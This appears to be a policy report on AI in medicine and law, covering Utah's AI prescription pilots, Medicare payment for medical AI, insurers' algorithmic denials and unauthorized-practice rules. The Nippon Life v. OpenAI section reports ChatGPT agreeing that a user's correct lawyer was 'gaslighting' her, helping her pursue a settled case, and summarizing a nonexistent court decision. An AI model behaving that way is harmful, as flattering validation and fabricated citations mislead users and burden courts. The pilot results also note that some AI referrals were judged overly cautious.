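In May the state released results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the remaining 9 percent. Physicians judged 69 percent of the AI's referrals appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious.

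A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. At least one of the two approved 97 percent of the AI's recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Fierce Healthcare called the sample small but didn't give the number of cases. If there were 250, for example, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, the first physician would have questioned about 16 of them, and neither physician would have approved about 5. With numbers that small, a few different judgments would noticeably change the rates.

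The results released in May came from reviewers who were all Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent evaluation. The earlier evidence was not independent either. Doctronic's application cited a study, co-authored by the company's two founders, in which its AI matched the clinician's treatment plan in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. That study also tested a different task, deciding how to treat a new complaint rather than whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

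About three months after launch, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When Doctronic's AI and its doctors disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the program benefited patients.

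### Why agreement does not establish safety

The reviewing physicians judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient takes metformin for diabetes and has developed kidney disease without knowing it. The patient truthfully reports feeling fine, and Surescripts shows regular refills. The AI approves the renewal and the physician agrees, because neither has seen the blood test that would have changed their decision. The case counts as a success in the results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded much of this in its memorandum, which lists information that a full health record may contain but a dispensing record usually lacks, such as kidney function, a recent pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop the drug.

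The reviews could also miss rare errors. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one renewal per thousand, the chance that 250 renewals would contain none is 0.999^250, or about 78 percent. For the 1,250 cases that the first two phases originally required, the chance would be 29 percent. But a service that handled 100,000 renewals a year would make about 100 such mistakes. The chance of detecting none during the reviews would be even higher if reviewers failed to recognize some of the dangerous mistakes they saw.

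According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between reviewers is a fair standard if the aim is to match ordinary practice. The comparison also suggests that one reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a renewal was right, since a colleague might well have decided otherwise. Tracking patients would be more informative, because it could show whether they had more side effects or hospital visits than similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs.

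The system may also change after the test. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had been too cautious about. Those are borderline cases, where a mistake is more likely. The office welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it, but a more permissive version would need its own evidence.

In early July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in its first phase about seven months after launch, so they had not begun by August. The pilot's original 12 months ran out in October, and the office must decide whether to extend it. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (October 9, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots.

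### The doctors' case for human review

National medical associations object mainly to the later phases, when the AI would act before any doctor looked at the case. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack appropriate physician oversight, because medicine depends on "judgment, context, and accountability." According to Dinsmore, the AMA wants AI to support physicians, not replace them. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. It cited the cases in which reviewers wanted more information or rejected a renewal as a reason to keep physicians involved.

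The best argument for their position is that an expiring prescription brings a patient with a long-term illness back to someone who can measure their blood pressure, order a test or notice that they have become confused. The patient may have no symptoms and no other reason to make an appointment. If renewal takes a few minutes on a phone, that contact may disappear, and the harm may take years to show. The Utah board warned that patients could stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years. A short pilot that counts complaints and adverse events would be unlikely to detect this.

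The agreement does limit the number of renewals a patient can get before seeing a clinician, in person or by video. The strength of the physicians' argument depends on how strict those limits are and whether the clinician at that visit has the patient's records.

The state replies that ordinary care often falls short of the standard the doctors describe. A physician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refill requests with little review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. In its memorandum, the office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free telehealth visit, but chose only to recommend this to patients and record their reasons if they declined. A requirement would have excluded many of the people the pilot was meant to help, since by one estimate 22 percent of adults in Utah have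 no primary care provider.

This is a good reason not to hold AI to a standard that nobody meets, but it is less convincing as evidence of safety, as the office acknowledged. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, while a chatbot has only text and a dispensing record. The office also accepted that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

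The benefits are also uncertain. Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. Taken at face value, that is 37,500 deaths a year, or roughly 375 in Utah, which has about 1 percent of the country's people. But Pavelle's category includes people who cannot afford their medicine, and a chatbot does not make it cheaper. The chatbot could therefore save fewer people than that, though perhaps still enough that delaying it would lead to deaths as well as inconvenience.

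In 2024, before the Utah pilot, the Federation of State Medical Boards issued guidance that treats AI as a tool and holds the physician who uses it responsible for the result. Doctronic cited the federation in its application because the guidance also calls for regulators and innovators to work together. But the guidance assumes that a physician decides whether to follow the AI's advice. In Doctronic's third phase, most renewals would reach the pharmacy without a physician making that decision.

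### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah approved more companies without waiting for Doctronic's independent evaluation. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health may renew psychiatric medicines except antipsychotics and controlled substances, and its AI must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidal thinking, mania or pregnancy. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state added three pilots in October 2026, covering acne prescriptions, refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

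The acne pilot goes furthest because it lets AI start a treatment. Nolla Health's system may diagnose mild cases in adults and prescribe creams or gels, at prices from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). It may not prescribe pills, and two physicians must independently approve each prescription during the first stage.

Utah has set different conditions for moving beyond full advance review. The figures for Legion come from TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, and the others come from state documents.

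| Company | AI's task | Cases physicians check in advance | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew common long-term medicines | 250 in each medication group | A benchmark, but no figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric medicines | 250 | More than 98 percent |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose and treat mild acne | Hundreds | At least 95 percent, with no missed safety exclusions |

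Doctronic's 91 percent agreement would fail either of the other companies' tests, and its 97 percent after a second opinion would still fail Legion's. This comparison is rough because the companies may measure agreement differently. Legion's standard allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases, and two doctors may not agree with each other that often. A threshold that high could keep a good system under full review indefinitely, or push the company to send every doubtful case to a physician, which would be safe but leave less work for the AI to take over.

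The state has also strengthened its checks. Outside evaluators will vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds, and if a serious adverse event occurs in one of the pilots that can start treatment, the system returns to full physician review. Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, two large hospital systems, have joined the state's effort, according to Bruce. Their involvement could make it harder to portray the program as a contest between doctors and technology companies.

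Mello had warned about "scope creep," in which a company significantly changes an accepted system without the level of scrutiny applied at first. The October pilots don't quite fit that description, because each company needed its own agreement. But the program moved from renewals to first prescriptions in nine months, before the public had any independent results from the renewals. In its slides, the state asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals.

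### Sandboxes elsewhere and licenses for AI

Texas, Arizona and Delaware also have sandbox frameworks, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, and Wyoming is also waiving rules for AI. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Each state handles medical licensing separately, so a company that gets permission in one state still needs it in the next. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years. The act might help a company that the FDA decided to regulate, but as Hooper Lundy describes it, it would not waive a state's prescribing law.

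Sandboxes are also temporary. Utah's office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and a first term cannot exceed 12 months. That makes it risky for a company to build a business on such an agreement, or for a clinic to reorganize its work around the product.

A license would last longer, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, ABC News reports. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed a licensing framework because AI tools increasingly work like clinicians. He does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors, who train for years and pass examinations before they practice alone. Utah's officials have described a similar process as one of several long-term options. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would supervise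 a "digital residency," and the licensing division would then police the system like any other practitioner.

The comparison with a doctor's license works only up to a point, because a medical graduate who passes the examinations will be much the same person a month later, while a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. Regulators would have to decide which updates require a new examination. Examining every update might leave patients with an old system while better ones waited for approval, but without any new examinations the license would soon apply to untested software.

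A license for AI would end the rule that only licensed people may prescribe, but it would also create a new interest group. Companies that had spent years qualifying would have good reason to support a demanding standard, especially one their competitors had not yet met. Carollo and colleagues found that states rarely repeal licensing rules.

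## Payers: how Medicare and insurers decide which medical AI spreads

Patients in Utah's AI prescription program pay for renewals themselves, but few American medical services could operate on patients' payments alone. A device with FDA approval can still fail because its buyers cannot recover the cost. Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, is the most influential payer because private insurers use the same billing codes and often base their own rates on Medicare's.

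### How a service gets a code and a price

A new service usually goes through four steps before Medicare pays a national rate for it:

1. A company or medical society applies for a code in CPT, the list of services that American doctors and insurers use for billing. The AMA owns the list, and its CPT Editorial Panel decides on new codes. The panel can issue a temporary code for an emerging service. A permanent code requires published evidence and widespread use.
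2. Another AMA committee, known as the RUC, surveys doctors about how long the service takes and how demanding it is. It also estimates the staff time, supplies and equipment involved, and recommends a value.
3. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, accepts or changes that value and converts it into dollars.
4. CMS or one of its regional contractors decides which patients the service is "reasonable and necessary" for. Private insurers make their own decisions.

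The requirement of widespread use is hard to meet, since few doctors will adopt a service that nobody pays for. Temporary codes help a little because Medicare's contractors can pay for services billed under them, but private insurers often treat a temporary code as a sign that the service is experimental.

The RUC only makes recommendations, though CMS usually follows them. For 2027, CMS proposed to accept 88 percent of them, according to the AMA's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026). CMS can also write its own billing codes without asking the AMA.

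CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) explains how a value becomes a rate. Each service has relative value units for the doctor's work (W), the expenses of the practice (P) and malpractice insurance (M). Leaving aside an adjustment for local costs, Medicare pays

(W + P + M) × C,

where C is a dollar amount called the conversion factor. It will be $32.63 in 2027, down from about $33.40, as Blake (2026), in *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*, reports.

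Suppose Medicare assigns a doctor's reading of a scan 1.0 units for the doctor's work, 1.4 for practice expense and 0.1 for malpractice insurance, and pays about $82. If software does the reading alone, the work units drop to zero and the payment falls to about $49, even if the software company charges $60 a scan. More practice expense units could in principle make up the difference, but CMS calculates them from staff time, supplies and equipment time. It has generally treated software as overhead, which it assigns largely in proportion to those inputs and the doctor's work, so a service that uses hardly any of them gets little for overhead either.

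According to Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026), CMS acknowledges that its payment systems fit clinical software poorly, because they were designed for services that consume material resources, while the software's value lies in proprietary algorithms that cost little to run again.

The right price is hard to find even with a better formula. If a program cost $50 million to develop, its developer needs $500 per use to recover that money over 100,000 uses, but only $10 per use over 5 million. A payer that sets a rate before anyone knows the volume is partly guessing, and a generous rate would be expensive if the software became popular. If payers instead paid whatever the company charged, the company would have no reason to charge less.

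Software that helps a doctor work faster is easier to adopt at first, because the doctor keeps the full fee and sees more patients. That gain may not last, because the RUC can survey the service again and recommend a lower value. In 2026 CMS also began applying a 2.5 percent cut to the work value of most services that are not billed by time, because it assumes doctors become more efficient.

Doctors also have a financial reason to care about each other's billing codes. Kent notes in *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule* that the law requires CMS to offset changes in relative values that would move total spending by more than $20 million. A valuable new code for one specialty therefore tends to lower everyone else's fees slightly.

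### Sedasys: cheaper than an anesthesiologist

Sedasys, a machine from Johnson & Johnson, gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. It tracked their breathing and oxygen, checked whether they responded to prompts, and reduced the dose if they became too deeply sedated. In *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation for Upper Endoscopy and Colonoscopy* (2011), Pambianco, Vargo and colleagues tested it in a randomized trial with 1,000 patients. Patients on Sedasys had less oxygen loss and recovered faster than those whose endoscopy teams gave them older sedatives by hand. The trial did not compare the machine with an anesthesiologist.

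In *Robots vs. Anesthesiologists* (2013), the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sedasys would cost about $150 per procedure, while an anesthesiologist typically added $600 to $2,000.

The FDA refused to approve Sedasys in 2010 but approved it in May 2013 with conditions. Doctors could use it only on fairly healthy adults and only for minimal to moderate sedation, and an anesthesia professional had to be immediately available. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had raised safety objections during the review. It had no vote, but the conditions addressed its main concerns, and it later issued guidance on how hospitals should use the machine. Propofol, the drug Sedasys delivers, can stop a patient's breathing and has no antidote, so the society had a safety reason to object, whatever the effect on its members' incomes.

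The conditions made Sedasys less attractive without ruling it out, since one anesthesiologist could be available to several rooms. Payment was a more basic obstacle. An anesthesiologist billed insurers separately for the sedation. An endoscopy center that used Sedasys got no additional payment and had to cover the machine's cost out of its ordinary fee for the procedure. Take the lower of the *Journal*'s estimates:

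| | Cost to the insurer | Cost to the endoscopy center |
|---|---|---|
| Anesthesiologist | $600 | $0 |
| Sedasys | $0 | $150 |

The machine saved $450 overall but cost the center $150. Some endoscopy practices also employed the anesthesia staff and earned money from their work, so they stood to lose more. Patients had little reason to object to the more expensive option, especially after 2015, when Medicare stopped charging them a share of the anesthesia bill for a screening colonoscopy.

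Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in March 2016, citing weak sales. Only a handful of American hospitals had adopted it. Goudra and Singh, two anesthesiologists, argued in *Failure of Sedasys* (2017) that the design was at fault. Many doctors and patients had come to prefer deep sedation, which the machine was not allowed to provide. If a patient remained uncomfortable, the team had to switch to another method or call for help.

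Demand for deeper sedation was growing. Liu, Waxman and colleagues (2012) found that the share of outpatient endoscopies with an anesthesia professional rose from about 14 percent in 2003 to more than 30 percent in 2009, and most of these patients were at low risk. But doctors and patients came to prefer deeper sedation while somebody else paid for it, so weak demand for Sedasys and the payment rules are not really separate explanations. A center that had to pay $600 for an anesthesiologist might have found moderate sedation good enough for many patients. Sedasys's design probably limited how far it could spread, and the payment rules removed the reason to try it even where it would have worked.

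### Eye screening and heart scans

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices, and many patients skip their yearly eye exam. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which photographs the eye in a primary care clinic and determines without a doctor whether the patient needs a specialist. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) had tested it on 900 patients, and it correctly identified 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and 91 percent of those without it.

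The CPT panel created a code for autonomous eye screening that took effect in January 2021. Medicare's contractors at first set the price region by region, and CMS introduced a national rate of about $45 in 2022. That was almost four years after the FDA's decision, although the product had good trial evidence and no serious opposition from the AMA.

At $45 per examination, a clinic needs enough patients to cover its costs. Suppose it spends $12,000 a year on the camera and staff and pays the software company $25 per examination. It keeps $20 from each examination, so it needs 600 a year to break even. A large clinic could manage that, but a small practice with 300 diabetic patients would lose money even if it examined all of them. Clinics have another incentive to use the software, because insurers reward them based on quality measures that count an AI eye examination as a completed one.

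AI analysis of heart scans is much better paid. Software can use an ordinary CT scan of the coronary arteries to estimate how far a narrowing restricts blood flow, or to measure the fatty plaque in the artery walls. Medicare pays hospitals for both through its outpatient system, which sorts services into price bands. CMS can put a new technology in a band before it has reliable cost data, so the payment doesn't have to be based on minutes of labor.

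| AI service | Temporary code | Permanent code | Approximate Medicare rate | Insurance claims, 2018 to mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening | None | 2021 | $45 | 15,097 |
| Coronary blood flow | 2018 | 2024 | $950 | 67,306 |
| Coronary plaque | 2021 | 2026 | $950 | 4,459 |

In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Wu, Wu and colleagues searched about 11 billion claims for 16 AI procedures. Only eye screening and coronary blood flow had passed 10,000 claims, and most of the others had hardly any. Use was growing quickly but was concentrated in richer, urban areas and near academic hospitals.

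No database contains every American insurance claim, but the total for AI eye screening would be small even after a generous correction. If the data included only one claim in ten, doctors billed for about 150,000 AI eye examinations in two and a half years. Nearly 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes and should have their eyes examined regularly. A billing code and a national payment rate were not enough to make the technology common by 2023.

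These counts are now more than three years old, and at least the heart business has grown considerably since. HeartFlow, which sells the leading blood-flow analysis, reported revenue of $125.8 million for 2024, up from $87.2 million the year before. At roughly $1,000 per analysis, that revenue implies more than 100,000 analyses in 2024, compared with the 67,306 that Wu and colleagues counted over more than five years. Plaque analysis has probably grown too, because several Medicare contractors agreed to cover it in late 2024 and it now has a permanent code. The 2027 edition of CPT adds 299 codes, 10 of them for AI (Twenter, 2026, *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set with 299 new codes*).

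Comparing the heart software with Sedasys suggests that a system that pays for each service favors AI that gives doctors something more to bill for over AI that makes existing care cheaper. The heart software's plaque analysis adds a billable service to a scan the hospital was already doing. Sedasys would have removed a billable service and put its own cost on the provider.

### AI that spreads without a code

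AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the doctor's notes, have spread quickly without a billing code. Kaiser Permanente, both an insurer and a provider, began offering one across its 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices in 2024. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Tierney, Gayre and colleagues, 2025) reported that more than 7,000 physicians in Kaiser's Northern California medical group used scribes in about 2.5 million visits and saved nearly 16,000 hours. That is a little over 20 seconds per visit, so scribes may appeal to doctors mainly because they dislike writing notes. More complete notes can also support higher bills, which may have helped scribes spread.

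Kaiser has another reason to buy useful AI, because its members pay a fixed premium and it keeps whatever it saves. The same applies to any provider that receives a fixed amount per patient. Such a provider would have seen a machine like Sedasys as a $450 saving rather than a $150 cost. CMS is also trying to pay for results in traditional Medicare. In December 2025 it announced ACCESS, a ten-year experiment due to start in July 2026 that pays for technology-supported care of chronic illness based on patients' outcomes rather than the time spent on them.

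### Why radiologists still have jobs

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Yet the profession kept growing. Deena Mousa (2025) reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year. Average pay had reached $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high.

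Few of these devices have their own billing code, but Medicare has paid extra for AI in radiology before. In the early 2000s it began adding a fee when radiologists used computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. By 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) then compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3 percent of cancers with the software and 87.3 percent without it. The difference was too small to show that the software did harm, but there was no sign of a benefit from software that was costing more than $400 million a year.

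The mammography case is strong evidence both that payment can spread a technology and that a payer's caution can be worthwhile. It also shows that a technology can be widely adopted without replacing anyone. Radiologists still read every mammogram, because the software was not good enough to read them on its own and federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret them.

Most of the later devices have been narrow too. A program that detects bleeding in the brain can move an urgent scan to the top of the list, but someone still has to check for tumors, fractures and everything else. This limitation should matter less as more general systems improve.

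Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. In an older study of Canadian hospitals, which Mousa cites, radiologists spent about 36 percent of their time on it and the rest on supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and similar work. If AI halved the reading time, each scan would need 18 percent less of a radiologist's time, and a 22 percent increase in scans would bring radiologists' total work back to its original level (0.82 × 1.22 ≈ 1).

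But the number of scans may not grow that fast. Christensen, Drake and colleagues (2025) projected that American imaging would grow by 17 to 27 percent over the next thirty years, depending on the type of scan, mainly because the population is growing and aging. Growth at that rate can offset a gradual improvement in productivity, but not a sudden one, unless faster and cheaper readings led doctors to order many more scans.

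Liability gives hospitals another reason to keep a person involved, and may also make radiologists wary of AI. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) described a missed brain bleed to mock jurors. The share who sided with the patient was 56 percent when no AI was involved and 73 percent when AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. A radiologist who uses AI therefore takes on some legal risk each time they disagree with it, while a hospital that let AI read scans alone would have nobody to share the blame with.

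In Sweden two radiologists normally read each mammogram, so AI can replace one reader without removing human review. In the MASAI trial there, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) found that AI support cut the number of readings by 44 percent without missing more cancers at screening. A public health system that employs the radiologists can use the time saved for other work. In an American practice, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, and Medicare pays the practice for each reading.

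AI had not replaced radiologists by 2025, probably mostly because the tools were narrow and radiologists do more than read scans. Hospitals wanted more radiologists because the number of scans was growing. Payment affects which tools radiologists use more than how many radiologists there are. But if AI can soon read most scans at least as well as a person, legal requirements and liability will matter much more, because there will be less technical reason for a radiologist to check each scan.

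### Medicare's 2027 rules

In July 2026 CMS proposed a separate category for clinical software, called Software as a Medical Service. Ropes & Gray reports that the outpatient proposal put 36 billing codes in the category and moved 21 codes into new-technology price bands at about their 2026 rates. Another ten codes covered software that analyzes laboratory test results. CMS proposed removing these from the laboratory fee schedule and having its contractors set their prices under the physician fee schedule.

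CMS meant the proposal as a stopgap while it works out a permanent method. Keeping rates steady would help companies that already have a good price, but a new company still would not know what its product will earn. It is also unclear what belongs in the category. The American College of Radiology (ACR) notes that CMS would classify a code for 3D printing as medical software.

CMS went further in questioning the AMA's role. According to the AMA, the agency asked for comments on the harms of the association's "monopoly over CPT-4 licenses" and on the "obvious conflict of interest" in letting the AMA recommend what doctors' services are worth. CMS also complained that the association's surveys have low response rates and often conflict with harder data, and said it was moving toward cost data it can audit.

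These criticisms have some merit. The AMA earns money from licensing CPT, and doctors surveyed about how long their work takes know that their answers affect their pay. But the AMA has added ten new AI codes, so it is not simply keeping AI out, and a federal agency that wrote all the codes would face its own pressure to hold down spending. Better data on doctors' time also would not fix the formula for software, because CMS proposed to allocate overhead based on physicians' work and clinical staff time, and autonomous software uses little of either.

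CMS can also bypass the AMA without abolishing its role. In July it proposed creating its own codes for services such as health coaching and group appointments. The Endocrine Society's *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary* interpreted the new codes as a sign that CMS might move away from the AMA's process altogether. In the final physician rule, announced on November 4, CMS went ahead with payment for both services and removed some steps from its rate-setting formula. CMS only requested comments on its questions about the AMA, so those questions do not by themselves change who writes the codes.

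The outpatient rule came out a day earlier. Muoio (2026) reports in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* that CMS moderated its most contested changes but kept them largely intact. But hospitals mainly disputed drug discounts and payments to off-site clinics, so this outcome doesn't show what happened to the software category.

Organized groups did win concessions in the physician rule. CMS had proposed halving the fee for the cheaper service when a doctor bills for a visit and a procedure on the same day, but Kent reports that it settled on a 20 percent cut. CMS had also planned to stop paying for remote monitoring when outside contractors do the work. In remote monitoring, devices send readings such as blood pressure from a patient's home. Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* that the agency put off the change until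 2029 after an outcry from virtual care companies. Medicare has paid for this monitoring only since 2019, but that was long enough to create an industry that could defend the payments. AI companies with established billing codes will presumably defend their payments too.

### Insurers use AI too

An insurer can use AI on its own paperwork without a billing code, and it keeps any savings. In a 2025 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, 84 percent of health insurers said they used AI or machine learning in some part of their business. The most controversial use is deciding which claims to pay and which treatments to approve in advance (prior authorization).

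ProPublica (2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using a program that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the program was simple sorting software for speeding up payment and that the reviews took place only after patients had received care. In a lawsuit, families accuse UnitedHealth of using an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off nursing home care too early. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

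The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 percent, because about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. That rate covers only appealed denials, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. KFF, a health policy research group, found a similar pattern across private Medicare plans in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed only 11.7 percent of denied requests and won 81.7 percent of those appeals, so the plans reversed about one denial in ten. The share of denials that were wrong is probably higher, because some patients with a good case never appeal. These figures don't show how much higher, or whether AI makes more mistakes than human reviewers did.

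A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's private Medicare plans had raised their denial rate for care after a hospital stay from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews during that period. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed to the increase but does not prove it, since a company can decide to deny more claims without automation.

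In a December 2024 AMA survey of 1,000 physicians, 61 percent said they were concerned that AI was increasing denials or would increase them. Doctors argue that an algorithm may overlook the details of a patient's case, that insurers do not explain how their systems reach a decision, and that a reviewer with hundreds of cases will simply approve what the computer suggests. Critics also raise this last objection to human oversight when doctors themselves use AI.

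Doctors have asked legislatures for a human veto over AI denials, with some success. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. The law still lets insurers use AI to approve requests faster or to prepare denials for a person to sign. Its protection will depend on how carefully that person reviews each case.

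Medicare has meanwhile extended automated review to its traditional program, which had required little prior authorization. In January 2026 CMS began WISeR, a six-year trial in six states in which private companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments that the agency considers prone to waste. A clinician must confirm each denial, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. Doctors' groups object that this rewards the companies for denying care. CMS says it will also judge the companies on the quality of their decisions, and it can penalize those that deny care improperly.

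## Legal advice: bar rules and general-purpose chatbots

Medicare's rates influence which medical AI hospitals buy, but people can use a chatbot without an insurer paying for it. ChatGPT will explain a lease or draft a lawsuit for anyone who asks, even though every American state reserves the practice of law for licensed lawyers, as it reserves prescribing for licensed clinicians.

### Who writes the ban and who enforces it

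Rules against the unauthorized practice of law forbid people without a license from doing legal work for others. State legislatures and state supreme courts write these rules, and they disagree about what counts as legal work. *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations* (Butler, 2026) quotes an Alaska court official who describes legal advice as applying the law to one client's circumstances and then recommending a course of action. Chatbots routinely do something very similar. Enforcement also varies. Bar associations send warning letters, prosecutors can bring charges in some states, and courts can punish offenders for contempt.

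The ban was once narrower. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, writes that many states once let almost anyone represent a litigant, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution let every voter do so. Illinois required a license, and in 1841 its supreme court justified this as protecting clients from the "unskillfulness of pretenders." Later in the century, lawyers faced stronger competition from corporations that did legal work without them, and in 1917 Illinois banned that as well. Protecting clients and protecting lawyers' income were both reasons to favor the ban.

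State bars can easily stop a company that sells legal help because they can identify it and it has a product to withdraw. Butler reports that Colin Rule, who runs the dispute resolution company ODR.com, once received a letter from a state bar and left that market immediately, without a court ruling on whether he had broken the law. It is much harder to stop people from asking a chatbot for help with their own cases, because the law lets them represent themselves, the conversations are private, and the company behind the chatbot sells a general tool that it never labeled a legal service.

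Older rulings protected some products that gave legal help without a lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that a nonlawyer was convicted in 1967 over a best-selling book on estate planning, but the conviction was overturned on appeal on free speech grounds. In 2014 South Carolina's supreme court allowed LegalZoom to sell legal documents because customers' own answers filled in the forms. A chatbot, by contrast, can choose the argument and write the text. Since October 29, 2025, OpenAI's terms have barred users from obtaining "tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement, but ChatGPT still drafts contracts on request.

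### Why an AI company cannot simply buy a law firm

A second rule prevents AI companies from solving this problem by hiring lawyers to check their software's work. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, forbids lawyers from sharing legal fees with nonlawyers or practicing in a firm that nonlawyers partly own. It is meant to keep investors from pressing lawyers to put profit ahead of a client.

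Together, the two rules bar an AI company from advising clients without lawyers and from owning the firm whose lawyers advise them. Doctronic could put a physician's name on its prescription renewals in Utah, but a similar business giving legal advice would be unlawful in most states. AI companies can still sell software to law firms. Some investors own a separate business that supplies a lawyer-owned firm with technology and staff for a fee, so they receive much of the firm's profit without formally owning it.

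### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

On March 4, 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago for practicing law without a license. According to the complaint (Nippon Life, 2026), Graciela Dela Torre had sued over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up all further claims in return for a payment. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she could not. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. It responded that he was. She fired him and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case.

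The judge refused in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit." By then Dela Torre had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added the insurer to it. Nippon Life counts 21 further motions in the first case and 44 motions and similar requests in the second, and attributes them all to ChatGPT. One filing cited a 2013 decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, but the volume and page number lead to unrelated cases. ChatGPT summarized the decision when the insurer's lawyers asked about it.

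The insurer makes three claims:

1. OpenAI interfered with a contract by inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement.
2. It aided an abuse of the legal process, because her filings were meant to punish the insurer.
3. It practiced law in Illinois without a license.

The insurer's own account weakens the first claim. It says Dela Torre told her lawyer on January 3, 2025 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and turned to ChatGPT only after he replied on January 7, so the chatbot is very unlikely to have given her the idea. It may still have helped her pursue the challenge and persuaded her to dismiss her lawyer, the only person telling her, correctly, that the case was over.

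The insurer's third claim relies on the Illinois Attorney Act, which says that "no person" may practice law without a license from the state's supreme court. The insurer did not plead the 1917 Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act, which Kalish considers the obvious fit for a company accused of advising customers. This makes the case harder, because the court must first decide whether a statute written for unlicensed individuals covers a company whose software produced the advice. Kalish thinks a human friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would plainly have broken the law.

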